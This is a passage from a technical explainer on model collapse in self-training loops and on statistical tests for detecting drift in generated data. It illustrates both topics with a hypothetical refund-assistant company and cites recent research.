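Accumulation worked less well for images. When a variational autoencoder, a type of image generator, was trained on photographs of faces, the error still rose each round, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. A similar loss on rare refund claims could be serious but barely change the average error.

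### Where the π²/6 comes from

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, building on earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues. The right answer to a situation $x$ is $x \cdot w^*$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, where $w^*$ is a list of $d$ unknown weights. The first model estimates the weights from $T$ real examples. In each later round, the latest model labels the same $T$ situations, with fresh noise added, and the next model trains on the result. The refund assistant is similar because its claims come from outside and the model supplies only the answers.

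Under accumulation, round $i$ contributes a fraction $1/i$ of the data available at that point. Its noise therefore shifts the estimated weights by only $1/i$ as much as the first round's noise did, and adds $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error. The total error after $n$ rounds is

$$E_n^{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

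The fraction in front is the error of the first model, which was trained only on real data. Since $\pi^2/6$ is about 1.64, the error never rises more than about 64% above that level, however many rounds are run.

Under replacement, each round's noise stays in the model at full strength, so the sum becomes $1 + 1 + 1 + \dots = n$. If the purely synthetic dataset grows with each round, the sum is $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots$, which grows like the logarithm of $n$. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the first model's under replacement, 5.2 times with the growing synthetic dataset, and 1.6 times under accumulation.

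### A fixed training budget

Accumulation requires more training compute every round. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a third way of using the data, in which the pool keeps growing but each model trains on a fixed-size subset. It tests each approach in three settings: estimating Gaussians, estimating a distribution by smoothing over the observed points, and fine-tuning language models.

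Replacing earlier data with generated data led to collapse in every setting. Accumulating generated data alongside the earlier data kept the models stable, although the share of real data in the pool approached zero. When models trained on fixed-size subsets of the pool, performance declined slowly.

The decline makes sense because a random subset contains less real data as the pool grows. If the refund company starts with 10,000 staff decisions and adds 10,000 assistant decisions per round, the pool contains 100,000 decisions after nine rounds. A random draw of 10,000 then includes only about 1,000 by staff. The company can instead reserve part of each training set for staff decisions, and how large that part should be depends on more than stability.

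Researchers disagree about which of the three workflows is realistic. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI laboratories accumulate data. For example, Meta trained the first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. They consider the alarming forecasts unrealistic because many of them assume that developers delete all their data after each round. Their argument is reasonable for training on the web, but a company that fine-tunes its assistant on the last 90 days of logs does discard everything older. If the assistant settles most claims, that loop is close to pure replacement.

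Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo co-authored all three papers in favour of accumulation, so these papers are not independent confirmation of each other.

### When accumulation works and when it fails

*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) tests the claim separately. It studies maximum likelihood in general, with a model that generates complete examples rather than labelling existing ones. Each round adds $n$ generated examples to the pool.

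They prove that self-training doesn't degrade the model under conditions similar to those in classical statistics. A small change in the parameters must cause only a small, smooth change in the probabilities. The data must contain information about every parameter, and the set of possible outcomes must not depend on the parameters. The number of examples per round, $n$, must also grow slowly with the number of rounds, $T$, roughly as a power of $\log T$. Then, with high probability, the model's parameters after $T$ rounds are within a constant times $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the true ones, and this bound doesn't get worse as $T$ increases. The proof contains the same sum of $1/t^2$ as the regression result.

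Without these conditions, accumulation can fail at once. Barzilai and Shamir construct a family of distributions for which the first model is almost perfect and the second is badly wrong with a fixed probability, however large $n$ is. The true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. The first model also gives a tiny probability, about $1/(4n)$, to values between 2 and 3, so there is about a one in five chance that at least one of its $n$ generated values falls there. The family includes distributions with an extremely narrow spike. Placing the spike on the stray value makes the data look so probable that maximum likelihood chooses that distribution, even though it fits the rest of the data poorly, including all the real data still in the training set.

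In another construction, a single family fails for every sample size, after a number of rounds that can grow as slowly as $\log\log n$. Barzilai and Shamir acknowledge that these examples are artificial and doubt that this kind of failure is possible without such abrupt behaviour. They also think that neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately. That is plausible for smoothness, but less plausible for the condition that the data inform every parameter, because large networks usually have many parameter settings that produce the same output.

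Keeping the old data helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the loop won't degrade. A developer who sees a sudden increase in an odd kind of output should check whether a few generated examples caused it, even if the pool still contains all the human data.

### One outside example per round

A self-training loop may not need to keep all its old data. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) study how little outside data can prevent collapse in exponential families, a large class of simple distributions that includes the Gaussian and the coin toss.

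Suppose the assistant learns only one number, the share of claims to approve, and re-estimates it in each round from its own $M$ decisions. On average, the new share equals the old one, but chance moves it up or down a little. A quantity whose expected next value is its present value is called a *martingale*. This one eventually reaches 0 or 100% and stays there, because all later decisions are then the same.

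Now let every round add $m$ decisions from outside. They pull the share towards the correct value with a force proportional to $m/M$. The random movement in each round has a variance proportional to $1/M$. Both become weaker at the same rate as $M$ grows, so even one outside decision among a million can balance the randomness. In the long run, the probability of finding the loop at parameters $\theta$ is

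$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-2m\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\theta)}$$

where $q$ is the distribution of the outside data and $M$ doesn't appear at all. This applies to maximum likelihood with large $M$, and only to families in which the expression can be normalised.

A model that avoids collapse can still be inaccurate. If 10% of claims should be approved and each round adds one human decision, the formula implies that the assistant approves fewer than 1% of claims almost half the time. It always recovers, unlike a collapsed model, but it is too unreliable to use. With 100 human decisions per round, the approval rate typically stays within about two percentage points of 10%, provided that the model's own decisions still far outnumber the human ones.

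A language model also must learn far more than one number. A decision about a late pizza helps estimate the overall approval rate, but not the rate for bruised fruit. If each type of claim has its own parameter, one outside example can restore at most one type that has disappeared. Jangjoo and colleagues warn that large neural networks have so many parameters that they operate under very different conditions from the classical statistics in their analysis.

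They also studied *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps parameters near preferred values. It prevented collapse in one of their examples. In another, which used Poisson-distributed counts, regularisation failed, but a small amount of outside data prevented collapse.

### How a share of 0.1% can do harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues are much more pessimistic in *Strong Model Collapse*. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), they prove that a model can stop improving as its dataset grows even if only 0.1% of the data is synthetic. Larger models tend to degrade more, up to the size at which a model can fit its training data exactly.

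Their set-up has no loop. As Barzilai and Shamir explain, a model trains once on a mixture in which some labels come from a linear rule that differs from the true one. A simple average shows how such a mixture can limit progress. Suppose the company estimates the average refund for a type of claim, and staff decisions vary with a standard deviation of 10 euros. A faulty model's decisions are 5 euros too high on average and make up a share $s$ of the data. The squared error of the estimate is then roughly

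$$\frac{10^2}{n} + (5s)^2$$

More data reduce the first term but not the second. If $s$ is 0.1%, the terms are equal at four million examples, and adding data beyond that helps little. If $s$ is 10%, they are equal at 400 examples. The theoretical limit exists at any share above zero, but a company with ten thousand claims would never notice it at 0.1%.

This result is compatible with the stability of accumulation, because error can stay bounded over the rounds and still stop falling as the dataset gets larger. Gerstgrasser and colleagues study how error changes over the rounds, while Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues study how it changes with the size of the dataset.

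### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, which they group into three families. Some define collapse as a rise in error on real data, whether any rise, a catastrophic rise or a rise without limit. Others define it by changes in the shape of the distribution, such as lost variety, missing rare cases, blurred categories or invented content. The remaining definition concerns the value of additional data.

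The accumulating regression loop with $d = 10$ and $T = 100$ can serve as a test case. After 100 rounds, its pool contains 10,000 examples, 1% of them real.

| What counts as collapse | Result for the accumulating loop | Collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| The error grows without limit | It stays below 1.65 times the first model's error | No |
| The error is higher than with the real data alone | It is 1.63 times as high | Yes |
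| Additional data are worth less than real data | The error is about 180 times as high as with 10,000 real examples | Yes |

The table also shows that a "stable" loop can still make a model worse. The loop generated 9,900 examples, and the final model performs worse than the one that never used them.

Researchers have disagreed about actual experiments for the same reason. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a study by Alemohammad and colleagues in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that accumulating data had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

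If degradation is defined as unlimited growth in the expected distance from the original, a small technical choice can decide whether a loop degrades. In the Gaussian loop, that distance grows without limit if the developer divides by $n-1$ when estimating the variance. It stays bounded if the developer divides by $n$, because the mean's expected squared displacement can never exceed the original variance. Yet both loops eventually lose all variety. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the unlimited growth comes from the wandering mean and not from the loss of rare cases, which many readers would assume to be the cause.

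The most useful definitions for the refund company are probably the loss of rare cases and the comparison with human data alone. Schaeffer and colleagues think most of the alarm is exaggerated, but they also regard the threat to rare cases as real. Error that grows without limit is a poor criterion in practice because any company would stop the loop long before it could be met.

### Models that train on each other's output

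So far, each loop has contained one model, but the refund assistant may also train on output from a supplier's model, which may itself train on something else. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents such arrangements as a graph. Every model and every source of natural data is a node, and an arrow runs from A to B if B trains on data from A. A model that trains on its own output has an arrow to itself.

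A node with no incoming arrows is a *stable source*. Natural data qualify, and so does a frozen model, which learned from the target population once and no longer updates. A frozen model's errors may be large, but they don't grow.

Wu and colleagues say a model collapses if its error becomes arbitrarily large compared with that of a model trained on equally many natural examples. An updating model collapses if no path of arrows leads to it from any stable source, or if it trains, directly or through other models, on a model without such a path. Other models do not collapse.

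Suppose the assistant trains on staff decisions, its own output and synthetic claims from a supplier whose model is retrained only on its own output. The supplier's model collapses because it receives no data from a stable source. The assistant then collapses too, even if staff decisions make up 90% of its data. The company can prevent the assistant's collapse by dropping the supplier's data, persuading the supplier to add natural data, or using one frozen version of the supplier's model.

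The mathematics behind this is simplest for one model that gets a share $s$ of natural data in each round. In linear regression, if $v$ is the squared error that a single round's noise adds, the total error follows approximately

$$E_t = (1-s)^2 E_{t-1} + v$$

With $s = 0$, the error grows by $v$ in every round. With any larger share, old errors fade and the total approaches a limit of $v/(1-(1-s)^2)$, which is 5.3 times $v$ for a natural share of 10% and 50 times $v$ for 1%. The graph therefore determines whether the error has a limit, and the shares determine the size of that limit. In the supplier example, the assistant's error includes a fixed fraction of a quantity that keeps growing.

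Adding one training link between two models can change the outcome for many models. In one of the paper's examples, several models learn from a frozen one, and none collapse. If the frozen model starts to learn from one of its students, it is no longer a stable source, and every model in the group collapses, including one that also receives natural data.

This result also explains why accumulation works. Wu and colleagues represent an accumulating loop as a chain with one node per round, in which each earlier model keeps supplying the same output because its dataset is stored.

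Wu and colleagues prove the condition for linear regression and, with very large samples, for a wider class of estimators. The result requires that each arrow in the graph carry at least a fixed share of the data and that the number of examples per round grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The collapse occurs in the limit of infinitely many rounds, so a company that retrains twice a year may replace the whole system before it notices any effect. The graph is still useful for finding weak points in a data pipeline, because it is easy to draw and needs no experiment.

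### A checklist for a real loop

A developer can check most of the following before the first round of training.

1. Draw the graph, including suppliers' models and any text of unknown origin. Find every updating model that no stable source reaches, and remove or freeze it. Record the exact version of each outside model, because a provider's update turns a frozen source into a moving one.
2. Find out whether the pipeline deletes old data. A rolling window of recent logs amounts to replacement if the model wrote most of them.
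3. If each round trains on a fixed number of examples, calculate how many will be human in round 10. Set this number deliberately instead of leaving it to a random draw.
4. Look at how the model generates its data. Low temperatures, beam search and rules that keep only confident answers all remove rare cases, and they do so in every round.
5. List the rarest cases that matter, and calculate $(1-q)^M$ for each. If the result isn't close to zero, add stored examples of that case in every round.
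6. Keep a test set of human decisions that never enters training, with enough rare cases to measure them separately. After each round, compare the new model with the first one and with a model that trained only on the human data.
7. Check whether anything outside the model accepts or rejects its answers. The theorems here assume that nothing does, and a good verifier can change the outcome.

The sixth item is the most important, because the theorems cover much simpler models than companies use. If the loop's model doesn't beat the model trained on human data alone, the loop has no benefit, whether or not it is stable.

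### The target has to stay where it is

All these theorems assume a fixed target. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the same true weights $w^*$ in every round, and all the models in Wu and colleagues' graph learn about one shared population. Shumailov and colleagues state that collapse occurs even without a shift in the underlying distribution.

When the refund window shrinks to 24 hours, last year's staff decisions are still a stable source in the sense of the graph, since nothing changes them, but training on them now keeps the assistant on the old rule. An assistant trained in an accumulating loop might show no loss of variety and no rise in error on last year's test set, and still approve a claim made after 30 hours. To detect this, the company has to compare its data with new cases from the target distribution.

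## Testing whether self-generated data have drifted

To test the assistant's output, the refund company needs fresh human decisions on claims from the target distribution. It can draw recent claims at random and have staff decide them under the current rule, without seeing the assistant's suggestions. As with the test set in the previous section's checklist, the company must never train on these decisions.

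Without such a sample, the company can only compare the assistant with an earlier version of itself, which shows whether the assistant has changed but not whether it is wrong. For example, its approval rate for next-day claims should fall after the switch to the 24-hour window, so a stable rate would suggest a problem.

Tests that only detect change are still useful, partly because they cost little to run. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send a model the letter "x" and record the log probabilities it assigns to possible first tokens of its reply. They then average the values for each token and compare the averages with earlier ones. On 290 altered versions of five small models, the method reached an AUC of 0.915. AUC is the chance that an altered model scores higher than an unaltered one, so guessing gives 0.5. A 100-question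 algebra test reached 0.878, and a comparison of longer replies reached 0.670.

A company could check every hour whether a supplier has updated a model that the company treats as frozen. This would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Chauvin and colleagues found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at six of the providers they monitored. The method works only on endpoints that return log probabilities, which 23% of the reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter did.

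### Drift in situations and drift in answers

The company can detect covariate shift without any human decisions, by comparing this month's customer messages with those in the training data. This comparison doesn't detect concept shift. After the refund window shrinks, human decisions change under the new rule, but the customers' messages, the assistant's answers and the combination of the two can all keep their old distribution. No test on the assistant's own logs can then detect the change, however large the logs are.

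Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, ran several tests on 20 artificial data streams in which the right answers changed but the inputs did not. Most tests that examined one input column at a time missed the change in four of the five families of streams. In the fifth, a flaw in the program that generated the data revealed it. Tests that compared inputs and labels jointly, using projections or kernels, detected the change in all five. These tests relied on true labels, but in a running system the label column often contains the model's own predictions, which don't reflect the new right answers.

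A few human labels can be enough if the company knows which claims are affected. Under the old rule, staff approved 90% of next-day claims. If they now approve only one of ten recent ones, the old rule can't easily explain the result, because it would produce so few approvals in only about one in 100 million samples of that size. If the company doesn't know which claims are affected, it needs a larger random sample.

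### The classifier two-sample test

If a classifier can distinguish generated data from human data, the two have different distributions. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the test in five steps.

1. Label the human items 0 and an equal number of generated items 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
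4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Compare this accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

If the two distributions are the same, each prediction is like a coin toss, so the accuracy on $n$ held-out items has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of $1/(4n)$. For 400 items the standard error is $\sqrt{1/1600} = 0.025$, so an accuracy of 55% is two standard errors above chance. Guessing would do at least that well only about 2% of the time.

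In the first section's example, the target approval rate for next-day claims was 10%, and the assistant approved 30%. A classifier that sees only the decisions does best by attributing approvals to the assistant and refusals to staff. It is then right for 30% of the assistant's decisions and 90% of the staff's, an average of 60%.

If the classifier's true accuracy is $\frac{1}{2}+\epsilon$, the chance that the test detects the difference (its *power*) is approximately

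$$\Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n}-\frac{1}{2}\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{4}-\epsilon^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms. With a true accuracy of 55% and $\alpha = 0.05$, 400 held-out items give a power of only 64%. Reaching 80% takes about 620, half of them human, plus the items for training the classifier.

The test can detect any difference the classifier can learn, including unusual combinations of features, and the items the classifier labels most confidently show where the samples differ. But the test is poor at detecting the loss of rare cases. If a category that makes up 1% of human claims disappears from the generated ones and nothing else changes, even the best possible classifier reaches only 50.5% accuracy. Detecting that small a difference from chance with 80% power would take about 62,000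 held-out items.

*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out two further weaknesses. The items used to train the classifier can't also be used in the test, and accuracy ignores how confident each prediction is. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) addresses the second weakness by using the classifier's probabilities. The resulting test approximates the likelihood-ratio test, which is the most powerful test when both distributions are known.

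### Maximum mean discrepancy

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) needs no classifier. It uses a *kernel*, a function $k$ that measures how similar two items are, and compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between them. For $n$ human items $x_i$ and $m$ generated items $y_j$, the usual estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

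The simplest kernel equals 1 for identical items and 0 otherwise. In the example of next-day claims, two decisions from the target agree with probability 0.82, two from the assistant agree with probability 0.58, and one from each agree with probability 0.66. The squared MMD is therefore 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. If the assistant's decisions had the same distribution as the target's, the squared MMD would be zero.

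A permutation test shows whether chance could explain an MMD this large. The developer pools both samples, randomly reassigns the labels "human" and "generated", recomputes the MMD, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The difference is significant at the 5% level if the original MMD exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

For text, developers often apply the kernel to *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text's content. With one common kernel, similarity decreases smoothly with distance, and given enough data, the test can detect any difference between the distributions of embeddings. With realistic amounts of data, the choice of kernel determines which drift the test catches. Two refund letters that differ only in the word "approved" or "declined" may have almost the same embedding, so the test could miss a large drift in decisions. The company should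 test the decisions separately.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a kernel that counts the positions where two texts differ, which detects fine-tuning, watermarks and quantisation (storing a model's weights with less precision) well. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the same approach detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time.

Nearest-neighbour tests are another option. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, count how often a reference item's nearest neighbour in the two samples combined is also a reference item. With 250 items per sample, this count was the best method for detecting a changed variance, while MMD was among the best for detecting a shifted mean.

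The second result seems relevant to model collapse, but the researchers made the second sample more spread out, whereas collapse makes generated data less spread out. In high dimensions, items from a narrow sample lie closer to the reference items than the reference items lie to each other. This lowers the count, but only a high count is evidence of drift in this test. A developer who wants to detect lost variety should therefore probably use the generated data as the reference.

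### Separating quality from coverage

Generated data can contain things people wouldn't write, or lack things they would. A single distance such as MMD doesn't distinguish these problems, but *precision* and *recall* do. The version in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) draws a sphere around each item's embedding that reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same sample. The spheres around the human items together form the human region $H$, and those around the generated items form the generated region $G$. Then

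$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[y_j \in H], \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[x_i \in G]$$

Precision is the share of generated items that resemble human ones, and recall is the share of human items that the generated data cover. As a generator loses variety, precision should approach 1 and recall should approach 0. Low-temperature sampling would raise the refund assistant's precision and lower its recall.

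Both measures ignore how often something occurs. If the share of a rare claim type falls from 1% to 0.1%, the few remaining examples may still cover all the human ones, leaving recall unchanged.

Recall can also greatly overstate a generator's variety. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) constructs a generator that produces only the two training items furthest apart. Each is the other's nearest neighbour, so the spheres around them are huge and cover almost all the real data. Precision is 1 and recall is close to 1, although the generator has practically no variety.

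*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) proposes *density* and *coverage*, which use spheres around the human items only, so a generated outlier can't inflate the score. But these aren't fully reliable either. *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed* (2025), a position paper, ran simple sanity checks on such metrics, and every metric failed many of them.

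### MAUVE and likelihood under a frozen model

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) combines both kinds of error in one measure for text. With $P$ as the distribution of human text and $Q$ as the model's, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ penalises text that people wouldn't write, and $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ penalises human text that the model wouldn't produce. Either can be infinite, as in the first section's example of the assistant that declines every claim. MAUVE avoids this by measuring the distance from each distribution to a mixture of the two, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$. For that assistant and an equal mixture, the distance is 0.051 nats from $Q$ and 0.021 nats from $P$.

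As $\lambda$ moves from 0 to 1, the points

$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\right)$$

trace a curve, where $c$ is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under it, and equals 1 only if the distributions are identical. Nobody can calculate the probability of every possible text, so the software embeds samples of both kinds, sorts all the embeddings into clusters and compares how often each kind falls into each cluster. Pillutla and colleagues used 5,000 generated texts per task, and their scores correlated with human judgements of quality.

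MAUVE detects repetitive or implausible text as well as missing topics and styles. It doesn't detect differences within a cluster, so it can miss the loss of a rare claim type that shares a cluster with a common one. A correct refusal and a wrong approval may also be in the same cluster.

A simpler measure uses a frozen reference model $R$ and compares the average log probability it assigns to generated and human text:

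$$\Delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ln R(y_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln R(x_i)$$

A strongly negative $\Delta$ means that the generated text contains sequences that are improbable under the reference, and a strongly positive one means that the text is unusually predictable. Garbled text lowers $\Delta$ and overused stock phrases raise it, so the two can cancel out. The measure can also miss lost variety, since a model that always writes the same reply gets a $\Delta$ of zero if that reply has average probability under the reference. Pillutla and colleagues observe that measuring how probable human text is under the current model has the opposite weakness, because that calculation never includes the model's output.

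Measured drift also depends on the reference model's training data. A reference model trained on last year's decisions may assign a low probability to a refusal after 30 hours, so the test would flag a correct answer as drift.

### How many human examples a test needs

Checking one known category can take far less data than comparing whole distributions. Suppose the company generates synthetic claims and knows that allergy complaints should make up 1% of them. If the share is still 1%, the previous section's formula for a missing type gives a chance of just under 5% that 299 generated claims contain none. Finding none in 299 claims is therefore enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the share has fallen. The classifier test needed 62,000 items to detect a similar loss because it didn't target a specific category.

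This calculation treats the 1% as certain. If the company has only 300 claims of each kind, and three are about allergies, all three would land in the human sample by chance about 12% of the time. With 500 claims of each kind and five about allergies, that probability falls to 3%.

For an average, the calculation depends on the size of the bias relative to the normal variation. Suppose the assistant's refunds are too high by $\delta$ standard deviations. Generated decisions are cheap, so the company can measure their average almost exactly, and the uncertainty comes from the human sample. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, the number of human decisions is

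$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a bias of 0.1 standard deviations requires 784 decisions. If refunds have a standard deviation of 10 euros, that is a bias of 1 euro. Detecting a bias of 5 euros requires only about 31 decisions, while detecting one of half a euro requires 3,136.

The company can reduce these numbers by having staff and the assistant assess the same claims. If their amounts correlate at 0.9, the differences between them have a standard deviation of only about 4.5 euros, and the company can detect a bias of 1 euro with about 157 claims. This is probably the easiest improvement, since the assistant can process any claim that staff have already decided.

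### How detectors compare

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) was an early, broad comparison of methods for detecting distribution shift, using two sets of small images. The shifts included noise, rotations and missing classes. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected, by number of new images.

| Method | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the existing image classifier, tested one at a time | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
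| MMD on compressed images | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| Classifier trained to separate old from new images | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The first method performed best overall. It needs no extra model because it checks whether the distribution of the classifier's predicted probabilities has changed. The two-sample classifier did badly with 100 images or fewer. Even with 10,000 images, the best method detected only 54% of small shifts, though it detected all the large ones.

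Pullu and colleagues made a more recent comparison using 137.5 million rows from the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They invented a label for each row and changed the labelling rule partway through. Where the change applied fully, it affected about 26% of labels in the strong version and about 1.4% in the weak version.

| Test | Detected, strong | Detected, weak | False alarms |
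|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with random features | 80.4% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 82.7% | about 14% | about 10% |
| Standard MMD on subsamples | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Each column separately | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first test approximates MMD with a fixed number of random features per row, which avoids comparing every pair of rows. The second projects the data onto random lines and measures how far one sample would have to move along them to match the other. The last two raised an alarm almost everywhere, so their detection rates are not evidence that they can detect drift. The column test did so because of two columns of identification numbers, which differed between the samples whether or not the data had drifted.

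A lack of data probably did not cause the failure in the weak setting. The weak change moved the share of positive labels by only about 0.6 percentage points, but a simple comparison of shares in random samples would detect that with 100,000 reference rows and 2.75 million new ones. Pullu and colleagues used consecutive rows instead, and their natural variation with the time of day could easily hide such a small change. The results come from a single run per scenario on one company's table, and some of the data behind the 3.2% also helped set the alarm threshold.

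### Checking every week

If a company runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on fresh data every week, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without drift ($1 - 0.95^{52}$). It can limit that chance to 5% with a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by 52 and so requires a significance level of about 0.1% each week. This makes each test less sensitive, so detecting a classifier accuracy of 55% with 80% power would take about 1,550 held-out items instead of 620.

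A *sequential test* allows the company to check after every item. One version works like a series of bets. For each new claim, a coin toss decides whether a classifier receives the staff's answer or the assistant's, and the classifier guesses which it is. The company starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by $1+\lambda$ after a correct guess and by $1-\lambda$ after a wrong one. If the two kinds of answer have the same distribution, the expected multiplier is

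$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\lambda)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\lambda) = 1$$

so the stake is a martingale, like the approval share in the previous section. A theorem called Ville's inequality states that a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The company can therefore raise an alarm at 20 and keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, however often it looks. It may retrain the classifier along the way, provided each guess comes before the answer's source is revealed.

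With a classifier accuracy of 60% and $\lambda = 0.2$, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 150 claims. With an accuracy of 55% and $\lambda = 0.1$, it takes about 600. So continuous checking requires little extra data if the drift exists from the start.

If the drift begins later, the stake will have shrunk by then and will need time to recover. The company can avoid this by dividing its initial stake into twelve parts and using one part each month to start a new series of bets. The guarantee still holds for the total, and drift at 60% accuracy that begins at the start of a month takes about 270 claims to detect.

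### Signs inside a training run

Developers can detect some signs of drift during training without human data. Xie and Hu recommend watching for a rise in the probability of the most frequent tokens, a fall in entropy, fewer distinct word sequences and early losses on rare cases. *Entropy*, $-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$, measures how evenly a model spreads its probability. Developers can also track reply length and how often phrases repeat within a reply.

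These signs can mislead because a correct change can also produce them. When the assistant's approval rate for next-day claims falls from 30% to the target of 10%, the entropy of its decisions drops from 0.61 to 0.33 nats, even though the assistant has improved.

Disagreement between copies of a model is another possible sign of drift. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model by self-distillation, using a second copy of it as the teacher. When the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step, entropy and the divergence between the two copies rose late in training. The model solved 34.4% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 56.4% when the teacher stayed frozen. But with a frozen teacher, entropy and divergence gradually fell, which Wang and colleagues interpret as the teacher becoming outdated.

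An alarm should therefore go off when the signs depart in either direction from the pattern of earlier successful runs. The signs are most useful for deciding when to collect a human sample ahead of schedule.

### How tests mislead

Many differences are harmless. If the assistant begins every reply with "Thanks for getting in touch" and staff don't, a classifier can separate the two almost perfectly even if every refund decision is correct. Detectors for single documents rely on the same kind of difference. Rabanser and colleagues' tests even found a shift between the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The tests had picked up a slight difference in how the sixes slanted, which didn't harm the classifier.

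*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) observes that much research on detecting shifts doesn't look for those that change performance, and Wang and colleagues found that harm doesn't rise steadily with MMD. The refund company can reduce the problem by testing only the decision, the amount and the reason, leaving out greetings and formatting. If a difference remains, it can have people label the new cases most easily distinguished from the old ones by a classifier. Rabanser and colleagues got good estimates of a model's accuracy this way by labeling only 0.1% to 1% of the images. This doesn't work for pure concept shift, because the affected cases look the same as before.

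The reference can also drift. Suppose the company compares each month's 1,000 decisions with those of the month before, and the approval rate rises by half a percentage point each month. The standard error of the comparison is about 1.3 points, so no single month stands out. After a year, the rate has risen from 10% to 16%, four standard errors above where it started. A fixed reference would reveal this, but it becomes outdated when the rule changes. The company needs to keep a dated reference for each version of the rule and check that its staff haven't started using a chatbot to make their decisions.

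Finally, a company may replace the human sample with a *judge model*, a language model that grades the assistant's answers. The test then misses any mistakes the judge shares with the assistant. Suppose the assistant gets 10% of claims wrong and the judge accepts six in ten of these errors. If the judge makes no other mistakes, the company measures an error rate of 4%. If both models learned the 48-hour rule, the judge accepts every outdated approval, and a larger sample makes the wrong result look more certain. Staff should therefore also check a random sample of the answers that the judge accepted. In the 10% example, 200 such answers would contain about 12 errors.

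## Deciding how much human data to use

Once a test has shown roughly how much the assistant's decisions differ from the staff's, the company can calculate how many new human decisions it needs. The calculation is simplest for a single average, such as the average refund for one type of claim.

### Bias against variance

Suppose refunds for this type of claim have a standard deviation of $s$, and staff decide $m$ randomly chosen claims under the current rule. Their average is correct in expectation but varies by chance, with a variance of $v = s^2/m$. The assistant can decide as many claims as the company likes, so chance hardly affects its average. But that average is off by a fixed bias $b$, which adds a squared error of $b^2$ however many claims the assistant decides. The human decisions alone are therefore more accurate when

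$$\frac{s^2}{m} < b^2, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad m > \frac{s^2}{b^2}$$

With a standard deviation of 10 euros and a bias of 1 euro (0.1$s$), the company needs more than 100 staff decisions to beat the assistant's average. With a bias of 5 euros (0.5$s$), it needs more than 4.

The company can also combine the two averages, giving the human one a weight of $w$. The expected squared error is then $w^2 v + (1-w)^2 b^2$, which is smallest at

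$$w^* = \frac{b^2}{b^2+v}$$

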